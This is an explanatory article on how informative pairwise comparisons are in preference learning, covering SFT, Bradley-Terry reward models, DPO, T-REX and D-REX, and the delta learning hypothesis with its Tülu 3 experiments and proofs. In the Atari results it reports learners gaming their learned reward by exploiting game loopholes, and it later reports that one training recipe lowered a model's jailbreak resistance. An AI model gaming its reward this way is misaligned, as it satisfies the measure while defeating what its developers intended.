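# How informative comparisons are in learning from human or AI preferences

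## What demonstrations and comparisons tell a learner

Preference learning trains a model on judgements that one output is better than another. Developers of language models use it to turn a system that has only learned to continue text into one that answers requests as people would like, and roboticists use it to teach robots how people want them to move. Its main alternative is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce examples of good behaviour that someone supplies. Imitation depends on how good the examples are. It is much less obvious what makes a judgement between two outputs useful, and researchers have given conflicting answers.

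Suppose a man asks a language model to write a note requesting that his upstairs neighbour, a drummer, stop playing after ten at night. Someone who wants to train a model for such requests can write a good note and have the learner (the model in training) practise producing it. This kind of example is called a demonstration. Alternatively, someone can read two notes and mark one as better. The request, the two notes and the mark together make a comparison, in which the note marked as better is the chosen response and the other is the rejected response. Another model, called a generator, often writes the notes.

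Comparisons appeal largely because judging an answer takes less skill than writing one. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training language models, holds that people and models can pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. Many people who could never find the right tone for a note to the drummer could still pick which of two notes she would take less badly. But choosing can still be hard. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two leading models of early 2025, where no fact settles which poem is better.

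### Copying a demonstration

The usual form of imitation for language models is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the learner gives to each demonstration. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

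Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstration, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token (a word or a piece of one), and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token. The probability that the learner, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token is $\pi_\theta$. The sum runs over the whole response, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. A token to which the learner gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so tokens to which the learner gave low probability have the most effect on training.

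The formula has no term for quality, so it applies to a gracious note and a rude one in the same way. Training on either makes the learner more likely to write that note, including details such as the sign-off.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A comparison contains no target text, so the learner needs some account of how judgements relate to quality. Nearly everyone uses the model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on two scores:

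$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to 0.5. The right side depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Suppose two clumsy notes to the drummer score 2 and 1. The better one wins the comparison with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or about 0.73. Two fine notes that score 9 and 8 give the same probability, $e^9/(e^9+e^8)$. But an imitator who copies the better note of each pair would copy a note that scores 2 in the first case and 9 in the second.

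| Pair of notes | Scores | Quality gap | Probability that the better note wins | Score of the note that an imitator copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clumsy ones | 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Two fine ones | 9 and 8 | 1 | 0.73 | 9 |
| A fine one and a clumsy one | 9 and 2 | 7 | 0.999 | 9 |
| Two equally fine ones | 9 and 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 9 |

Adding 7 to every score therefore doesn't change the result of any comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state this more generally: adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to all the scores for that prompt leaves the predicted preferences the same. Comparisons can put the clumsy and the fine notes on one scale only if some judge also compares across the two groups, directly or through a chain of other notes. Even then, the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

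The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that scores can express judges' preferences, but real preferences can violate this. If people prefer note A to B for its tact, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its humour, no assignment of scores fits. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting Bradley-Terry to such data yields the closest set of preferences that scores can express, with closeness averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The choice of pairs therefore affects which scores the learner arrives at, as well as how precisely it estimates them.

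### From scores to a trained model

There are two common routes from comparisons to a better learner. The longer one has two stages, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took it at OpenAI to make InstructGPT out of the language model GPT-3. They began with SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Then contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine outputs yields 36 comparisons. On these the researchers trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (winner and loser), its loss is

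$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the label that the judge actually gave, so the loss falls as the reward model scores chosen responses further above rejected ones. Since a shift of all scores leaves the loss unchanged, Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero by hand. They set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

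In the second stage the learner writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the learner to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score. The second measures how far the learner has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the learner from before this training, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the learner could drift towards odd texts on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. During this stage the learner trains on notes that no judge has seen, which is one way comparisons between poor notes might lead to a good one.

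Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route, direct preference optimization (DPO). They start from a known fact about the objective above: for the learner that maximizes it, the score of a response equals $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is very expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so the term cancels, and a loss remains that needs no separate reward model:

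$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction is the probability that the learner now gives a response, divided by the probability it gave that response before training. At the start of training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The loss falls when the chosen response's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions, it can fall even while both responses become less likely.

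One part of a DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response, as SFT on that response would, and the other lowers the probability of the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues show that a weight multiplies both parts, and that it is large when the learner ranks the pair incorrectly and small once it ranks the pair correctly. When they left the weight out, the learner could degenerate. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still presents DPO alongside SFT.

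The clumsy pair and the fine pair have equal preference probabilities, but they need not have equal effects on the learner. DPO on the clumsy pair raises the probability of one particular clumsy text. The learner may pick up tact from the contrast or just the wording, and the Bradley-Terry model does not predict which.

### One bit against a whole response

A comparison label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a study of robots that learn from people, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) give this limit as the reason one comparison is much less informative than one demonstration. Text, by contrast, can carry up to $\log_2 V$ bits per token, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, according to the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). With a vocabulary of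 100,000 tokens, the maximum is almost 17 bits per token, so a 60-token note could hold about 1,000 bits. Real notes hold far less because most of their words are easy to predict.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) attributes the difference to the options a person chooses from. A judge picks one of two options, while a demonstrator implicitly picks from everything he could have done. A man who writes the drummer a short, friendly note has passed over every long note and every threat. The paper's simulations used small grid worlds in which a program inferred a hidden reward from a simulated person's answers. Demonstrations ruled out wrong rewards quickly and then stopped helping much, while comparisons worked more slowly but ended up more precise. The result assumes that demonstrators act the way they want the learner to act, but people don't always do this.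 Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that passengers want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

Most of the bits in a demonstration have nothing to do with why it is good, so having more bits does not by itself make demonstrations better data than comparisons. The friendly note, for example, also contains the drummer's name and a choice of "cheers" over "thanks". Morris and colleagues argue that SFT cannot separate such details from the useful structure, so the learner has to absorb them all. They tested this on school mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, letting training adjust only 13 numbers. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while SFT raised it to 83. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95 and 84 per cent respectively. The result applies to comparisons only by analogy, since the reward marked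 single answers as correct rather than comparing answers. Morris and colleagues also note that the SFT solutions did not come from the model being trained, which may account for part of the difference.

A comparison removes some of the irrelevant detail. If the chosen and rejected notes open with the same sentence, the terms for that sentence cancel in the DPO loss, whereas SFT on the chosen note would train on every word of it.

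A comparison label can carry at most one bit, and it usually carries less. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes at a constant rate, each labeler would be wrong in about 16 per cent of cases, and a label with that error rate carries at most 0.36 of a bit. Asking for finer judgements does not always help. In the simulations of *When Less Is More* (2025), rankings inferred from plain better-or-worse labels were closer to the true ranking than those inferred from graded labels. Whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative depends on the setting. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a toy environment in which demonstrations are more informative, but changing a few parameters makes comparisons more informative instead.

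### What "low quality" can mean

Preference labels can come from people, as in InstructGPT, from an AI judge or from a rule. Tülu 3, an open recipe for training language models, uses GPT-4o to score several responses to each prompt. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this costs about $10,000. It instead uses a rule that labels the response from the larger of two related models as better, even though the smaller model sometimes writes the better one. Some rules are less likely to mislabel responses. For example, Lambert describes prompting a model with and without an instruction to write in lowercase, and a program can check which response complies. A rule can also turn demonstrations into comparisons by treating the demonstration as chosen and the learner's own output as rejected, as in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026).

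With so many sources, people complain of low-quality comparisons and mean quite different faults.

Both responses in a comparison may be poor. For example, two notes might both call a drummer selfish, and one might also threaten to ring the police. A judge who marks the milder note as better is right, but the pair is weak if neither note improves on what the learner already writes.

The label may also be wrong, with the threatening note marked as chosen. DPO then trains the model to favor the worse response. Bradley-Terry allows for such errors. At a quality gap of 1, it predicts that the lower-scoring response will be marked as chosen in 27 of 100 comparisons.

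Sometimes the responses hardly differ. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that must learn how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour, and asks its owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1. In theory the question is ideal because either answer would halve the range, but no passenger could feel the difference, so the answer is close to random.

The last fault is an obvious but irrelevant difference between the two options. If two notes are equally tactful but one is twice as long and has headings, judges tend to pick the longer one. Length is then a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label but isn't what judges are meant to reward. The learner can end up writing long notes to drummers even if every judge answered honestly. Lambert warns that systematic biases of this sort pass directly from the data into the model.

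These faults occur independently. A developer who filters a dataset by response quality alone will keep two excellent notes even if they are impossible to tell apart, and discard two terrible ones even if they differ clearly in tact and are labeled correctly.

### Four views

Whether that filter is a mistake depends on which of four views is right. Geng and colleagues hold that a quality gap between the two responses is enough, so even pairs of weak responses can improve a learner. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, hold that the quality of the chosen response largely determines the result. They base this on the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss. A third view is that the choice of pairs matters most, because some pairs give far more information about the unknown scores than others, as measured by Fisher information. Pukdee and colleagues support this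 view with their finding that learning speed depends on how decisive the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the responses. The fourth view is that a learner should rely mainly on demonstrations and use comparisons, though they are unreliable, to correct what the demonstrations get wrong.

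## The view that a quality difference is enough

Researchers tested the idea that a learner can learn from two poor examples on video games and simulated robots before applying it to language models. They were interested because people who want a machine to do a task are often bad at the task themselves. Someone who dies early in every game of Breakout can still tell which of his games went better. A learner that imitates him will die early too, so it needs the ranking to outperform him.

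### Ranked failures in games and robotics

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method built on this idea. It takes a handful of recorded performances, ranked from worst to best, and fits a reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry loss. In Atari games, the model assigns a number to every four consecutive screen frames, and a recording's score is the sum of these numbers. A reinforcement learning program then plays the game for 50 million frames to maximize the learned reward.

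Earlier methods of inferring a reward function looked for one that made the demonstrations appear nearly optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does this for any demonstrations, because every behavior gets the same total reward. A single ranked pair of demonstrations rules out that reward function, because the better one must get a higher total.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings from a program at successive stages of its training, when it still played badly. They ordered the recordings by true game score but hid the on-screen score and remaining lives so that the reward model couldn't read them. The learner trained with this reward model outscored the best recording in seven of the eight games. An imitation method given the same recordings scored below the average recording in all eight.

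Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then removed the need to rank demonstrations by hand. Their method, D-REX, trains an imitator on unranked demonstrations, then replaces a share of its actions with random ones to make it worse. For Atari they used five noise levels, from 2 to 100 per cent, and recorded 20 games at each. The method labels the recording with less noise as the better one, so no judge takes part. It assumes only that the imitator beats random play and that more noise makes it worse. D-REX outscored the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks (seven Atari games and two simulated robots).

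| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

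These scores slightly overstate how well both methods perform, since each is the best of three training runs. The two very high Q*bert scores are also poor evidence that either method learned what made one recording better than another. The T-REX reward model predicted Q*bert scores badly, and its learner scored highly by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The D-REX learner exploited a known loophole in the game. In Pong the T-REX reward model gave higher rewards to long games that neither side wins by much, and in Hero its learner never scored a point. D-REX still did well without Q*bert, beating the best demonstration by 39 per cent on average across the other Atari games, even with the Pong failure included.

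T-REX didn't need perfect rankings. Brown and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to watch pairs of recordings and pick the better player. The workers' majority labels were right for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in about 15 per cent of pairs. It also learned a useful reward when the researchers ranked recordings of the robots by date alone, assuming that a program performs better later in training.

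Brown and colleagues also asked when a learner should be able to overtake its demonstrator, and proved that it will if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the true reward that the best possible behaviour $\pi^*$ would earn, minus the average that the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ earned. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained learner's behaviour is from the best behaviour, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Poor demonstrations make the left side larger, so they leave more room for improvement. But the condition is hard to meet, because with $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, the largest error is multiplied by 200. A learner can succeed without meeting the condition, and the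 experiments suggest that this happens often.

Their second argument applies more directly to pairs of poor recordings. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as enemies hit and lives lost. A ranked pair then rules out every set of weights that would favour the worse recording, and this constraint depends only on the difference between the two recordings' features. Two bad games can therefore narrow down the weights as much as two good ones. If each constraint cuts the remaining possibilities at random, $k$ of them leave a fraction $2^{-k}$, so seven would remove 99 per cent. Real pairs don't cut at random, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, and a thousand pairs that all show the same difference would rule out little more than a single pair would.

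The method may not carry over to DPO. The game-playing learner practises for millions of frames, and a rough measure of what is good can lead it to behaviour that no recording contains. DPO only adjusts the probabilities a language model gives to texts that someone else has already written.

### Training on wrong answers only

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested this idea on language models using pairs of wrong answers. They had Llama 3 8B (Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer each question ten times, and discarded every correct answer. Then they asked a model which of two wrong answers was less wrong. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11.

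Models are not very good at this. Across all models and methods of asking, their judgements matched a measure based on the true answers 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best method had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 5 and kept only the 10 per cent of pairs with the widest difference in score. It reached 71 per cent.

Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 of these pairs per experiment. With the best labelling method and answers from all three models, its accuracy rose from 14.2 to 30.3 per cent on shortest-path problems and from 2.7 to 12.9 per cent on writing biographies. Accuracy on two multiple-choice tasks changed by about one point each, and they suggest that a short list of options leaves less room to improve. Each task had only about 60 test questions or fewer, so the one-point changes are not meaningful, but the doubling on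 shortest paths is hard to attribute to chance.

The learner apparently didn't need to copy the style of GPT-4o, whose wrong answers may contain a good deal of sound reasoning. When all the wrong answers came from Llama 3 8B itself, accuracy on shortest paths still reached 29.2 per cent. But GPT-4o still chose the labels, so the data did include some of a stronger model's knowledge.

Correct answers are still useful. On a task of filling in missing entities that satisfy several facts, training on pairs of a right and a wrong answer raised accuracy from 55.5 to 80.5 per cent, while training on pairs of wrong answers reached at most 62.7 per cent. On a shortest-path task, pairs of wrong answers did better, reaching 30.3 per cent compared with 26.8 per cent for pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

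Yao and colleagues found no significant relation between the accuracy of the labels and the gain in correct answers. This counts against the idea that the learner was picking up degrees of wrongness, because more accurate labels should then have helped more. Labels taken straight from the true measure raised shortest-path accuracy to only 22.6 per cent, less than GPT-4o's imperfect labels did. GPT-4o's filter also selected pairs with a wide difference, which may explain its advantage, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the labels.

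### The hypothesis and its first tests

Geng and colleagues turned these hints into what they call the delta learning hypothesis. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, on whatever scale one cares about. The hypothesis says that there are natural pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$ for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than what the learner can already do, so that SFT on it hurts or at best does nothing.
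2. Preference training on the pair makes the learner better than the chosen response.

The claim is only that such pairs exist. Some correctly labelled gaps may not help, and Geng and colleagues themselves found a few that did harm. The claim matters because these pairs are also said to be common and easy to make.

The researchers started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, scored by GPT-4. They removed every response from a model rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. The highest-rated model left was Vicuna-33B, at 1,091, which was below both of the models they trained, Llama 3.2 3B (1,103) and Llama 3.1 8B (1,176). On eight standard benchmarks, SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 3B model's average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses raised it to 59.0.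 The 8B model's average fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with SFT and rose to 64.5 with DPO.

The harm from SFT is large and the benefit from DPO is small. As with the wrong answers, a much stronger model had decided which response was better. The pilot therefore shows that the responses can be weak, but it doesn't test whether the labels can also be weak.

A more artificial experiment by Geng and colleagues removes doubt about the labels, because $\mu$ is the number of bold section headings in a response, which a program can count. They had a model write responses with an exact number of headings, such as two, three or nine, and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them. Before training, Llama wrote 5.9 headings on average when asked for bold sections.

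| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

A learner that already wrote about six headings was trained only on responses with two or three, and it then wrote 81. The reversed and equal pairs show that the direction of the difference caused this. If DPO had a general tendency to add headings, training on equal pairs would have added them too.

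A response with 81 headings scores very well on the chosen measure, but it has a heading on nearly every word, and nobody would want it. The pairs were all consistent with "more is better", and none included a response with too many headings, so they gave the learner no evidence of where to stop. DPO's updates do shrink once the learner ranks a pair correctly, and the reference model is supposed to limit how far the learner moves, but neither prevented the overshoot here. SFT also overshot when the examples had nine headings, though by much less. Surpassing the chosen responses is therefore good only as long as moving further in the direction the data favors still improves the responses.

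The next experiment used quality in the ordinary sense. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. Its average across eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence on its own, although scores improved on seven of the eight benchmarks. The 1.1-point gap between the two DPO runs is better evidence that the label mattered, because both runs used identical text.

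### Replacing the Tülu 3 data

These effects are too small to justify changing a training recipe. A test at the scale developers work at drew more attention. The preference stage of Tülu 3 trains an 8-billion-parameter learner on responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but generated new responses with two small models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. In each of the roughly 265,000 pairs, they labelled the 3B model's response as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected, instead of using GPT-4o to decide. Generating the responses took about 6 per cent of the computation that the original data needed.

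| Data for the preference stage | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average of the learner after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several strong models | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses at 4.44 out of 5 and the Qwen 3B ones at 3.98, yet the two datasets produced equally good models. The recipe worked on another starting model, OLMo 2 7B, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when the model was trained on its own developers' data. It also worked with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, although the average was a point lower.

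Qwen 3B and the learner have nearly the same average score, but they are good at different things. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the learner 31.2, so the learner's rise to 42.6 can be explained by training on responses from a model much better at mathematics. Other benchmarks give clearer evidence for the hypothesis, because the learner started ahead of the model that wrote its chosen responses and still improved, as the hypothesis predicts. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, the learner went from 71.3 to 78.6, although Qwen 3B scored 64.0. On school mathematics problems, training on the Llama pairs raised the learner from 76.0 to 81.5, although the Llama 3B model that wrote the chosen responses scored 75.7. Even the Qwen 1.5B pairs raised it to 79.8, although Qwen 1.5B scored only 66.2.

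Geng and colleagues read through pairs of responses and found no one consistent difference for the learner to pick up. Sometimes the 3B model got a sum right and the 1.5B model got it wrong. In other pairs the 3B model gave more detail, or worked through a problem where the 1.5B model gave only an answer. The rejected responses were also longer on average, perhaps because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. The learner may therefore have learned partly to ramble less, which is useful but wouldn't teach it anything about the world.

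In the safety tests, the quality difference was reversed. Qwen 3B is better than Qwen 1.5B at most things, but it is more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training and draw out harmful answers. Averaged over three tests, it resisted 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for the smaller model. After training to prefer the larger model's responses, the learner's own resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 per cent. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1 per cent, so the training prompts probably account for much of the drop. Geng and colleagues suspect that the reversed difference accounts for the rest. Labelling the larger model's response as better transfers every difference between the two models, including those where the larger one is worse.

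### Why the difference can point the right way

It still seems odd that two poor teachers could improve a better student. Geng and colleagues prove that they can in a much simpler setting, logistic regression, where one can follow every step. The learner sorts points into two classes. Each point $x$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a bell curve, and its true class depends on which side of a plane through the origin it lies. A vector $\theta^*$ of length 1, at right angles to the plane, fixes the truth. The learner has its own vector $\theta_0$ and its own plane, and it misclassifies the points that lie between the two planes. Its error rate therefore depends only on the angle between the vectors:

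$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\alpha_0, \qquad \alpha_0 = \cos(\theta_0,\theta^*)$$

For example, a learner that is 80 per cent accurate is 36 degrees from the truth, with a cosine of 0.809. A teacher that is 70 per cent accurate is 54 degrees from the truth, with a cosine of $\alpha_c = 0.588$, and one that is 60 per cent accurate is 72 degrees from it, with a cosine of $\alpha_r = 0.309$.

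Both teachers label every point with a 0 or a 1. The 70 per cent teacher's label $y_c$ always counts as chosen and the 60 per cent teacher's label $y_r$ as rejected, whichever of them is right. Training raises $\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)$, where $p_\theta(1\mid x) = \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$ is the probability that the learner gives to class 1. For a single label, the gradient is

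$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \big(y - \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big)\,x$$

The term with $\sigma$ is the same for both labels, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the step for a pair is $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. When the teachers agree, the step is zero, so their shared mistakes have no effect. When they disagree, the learner moves towards the answer of the 70 per cent teacher, which is right in more than half of these cases.

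Averaging over all points gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c-y_r)\,x\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

so the learner moves, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' directions. The part of that difference that lies along the truth has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is 0.279 here. It would be positive for any two teachers of unequal accuracy, however bad both were.

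The rest of the difference is at right angles to the truth and comes from the teachers' errors. It does harm only as far as it lines up with the learner's own error. Write $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the parts of the learner's and the two teachers' vectors, each scaled to length 1, that are at right angles to the truth. The learner starts to improve exactly when

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle > 0$$

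The first part is the useful signal, which in the example is $0.279 \times 0.345$, or about 0.096. It shrinks as the learner gets better, because a learner close to the truth has little left to correct. The second part measures how much the teachers' errors would increase the learner's own errors.

That second part is nearly always small when there are many dimensions, because two random directions are then almost at right angles. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, a formula in the proof guarantees improvement for at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs once $d$ exceeds about 1,600. Geng and colleagues give a more conservative threshold of 2,000. At that size, the harmful part is typically around 0.015, a sixth of the useful signal.

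So the difference does point the right way, but it doesn't improve the learner much. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the learner's, the learner in this example can improve from 80 per cent accuracy to at most 80.2. Training beyond that point makes it worse, because the loss in the proof keeps moving the learner towards the direction of the difference itself. A learner that ended up there would be about 57 per cent accurate, worse than either teacher, which is why the theorem includes a stopping time. The 81 headings may be a similar case, in which the learner followed a good direction well past the point where it helped.

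The proof explains how weak pairs can help at all, but not why the Qwen pairs produced a gain of six points. Language models may benefit from something the simple learner lacks, such as good habits they already have, which the contrast brings out more often.

### When the errors are related

The 90 per cent guarantee depends on the teachers' mistakes being unrelated to the learner's, which is doubtful for language models. Their developers draw on much of the same public text, and Tülu 3 is built on a Llama 3 model, so the Llama pairs came from models related to the learner. A misconception that is common on the web is likely to appear in all these models.

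The condition on $\kappa$ shows when this matters. If the 70 per cent teacher shares the learner's errors and the 60 per cent teacher makes unrelated ones, training fails once the correlation between the 70 per cent teacher's errors and the learner's exceeds about 0.25, which is a weak correlation. But if both teachers share the learner's errors to the same degree, the harmful part turns slightly negative and training works better than before. The 60 per cent teacher makes every kind of mistake more often, including the shared ones, so moving the learner away from that teacher also moves it away from the shared mistakes.

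Suppose the learner and the larger generator both begin every note to the drummer with a stiff "I hope this message finds you well", while the smaller generator leaves out the greeting. All the chosen notes then have this opening and none of the rejected ones do, so training strengthens the learner's bad habit. If both generators open that way, the phrase's effect cancels out. If the smaller one uses it three times per note, the learner might even lose the habit.

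The experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own answers is the extreme case, since the better teacher there is the learner, and shares all of its errors. Putting the learner in the place of the better teacher turns the condition into

$$\cos(\theta_r,\theta_0) > \frac{\alpha_r}{\alpha_0}$$

In this setting, a learner can gain from rejecting a weaker model's answers only if that model makes the learner's own mistakes in a worse form. For an 80 per cent accurate learner to gain from a 70 per cent accurate sibling (a model from the same family), the two must agree on at least 76 per cent of points, compared with about 66 per cent if their errors were unrelated. Siblings plausibly share mistakes in this way, which fits the small gain that Geng and colleagues observed.

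Related errors can therefore ruin a dataset of weak pairs or make it work, depending on which of the two generators shares more of the learner's mistakes. One could check this for a given dataset by counting how often each generator repeats the learner's wrong answers on questions with known solutions. Geng and colleagues reported the generators' accuracy but not this count, which can't be inferred from accuracy.

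## The view that the chosen response decides the result

Geng and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can save money on responses, as long as one in each pair is better than the other. Pan and colleagues, in a 2025 NeurIPS paper, would spend the money on the chosen response, because they argue that the quality of the rejected response matters much less. They offer three theorems and a set of experiments, and the experiments are more convincing.

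### Responses missing from the data

Suppose the best possible note to the drummer suggests swapping phone numbers, but no note in the dataset does. According to a theorem of Pan and colleagues, a step of DPO leaves that note's probability unchanged. The loss contains only the notes in the pairs, so it does not directly train the model to write any other.

A note in the data becomes more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the learner's current probabilities imply, and less likely if it wins a smaller share. At the start of training, the implied share is one half for every note, so a mediocre note that wins most of its comparisons becomes more likely, even if its opponents were dreadful.

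The proof treats the learner as a table with a separate adjustable entry for every possible response. The probability of a missing note could still change slightly, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. But the probabilities of all missing notes would change by the same factor, so training could not favour the good ones over the bad.

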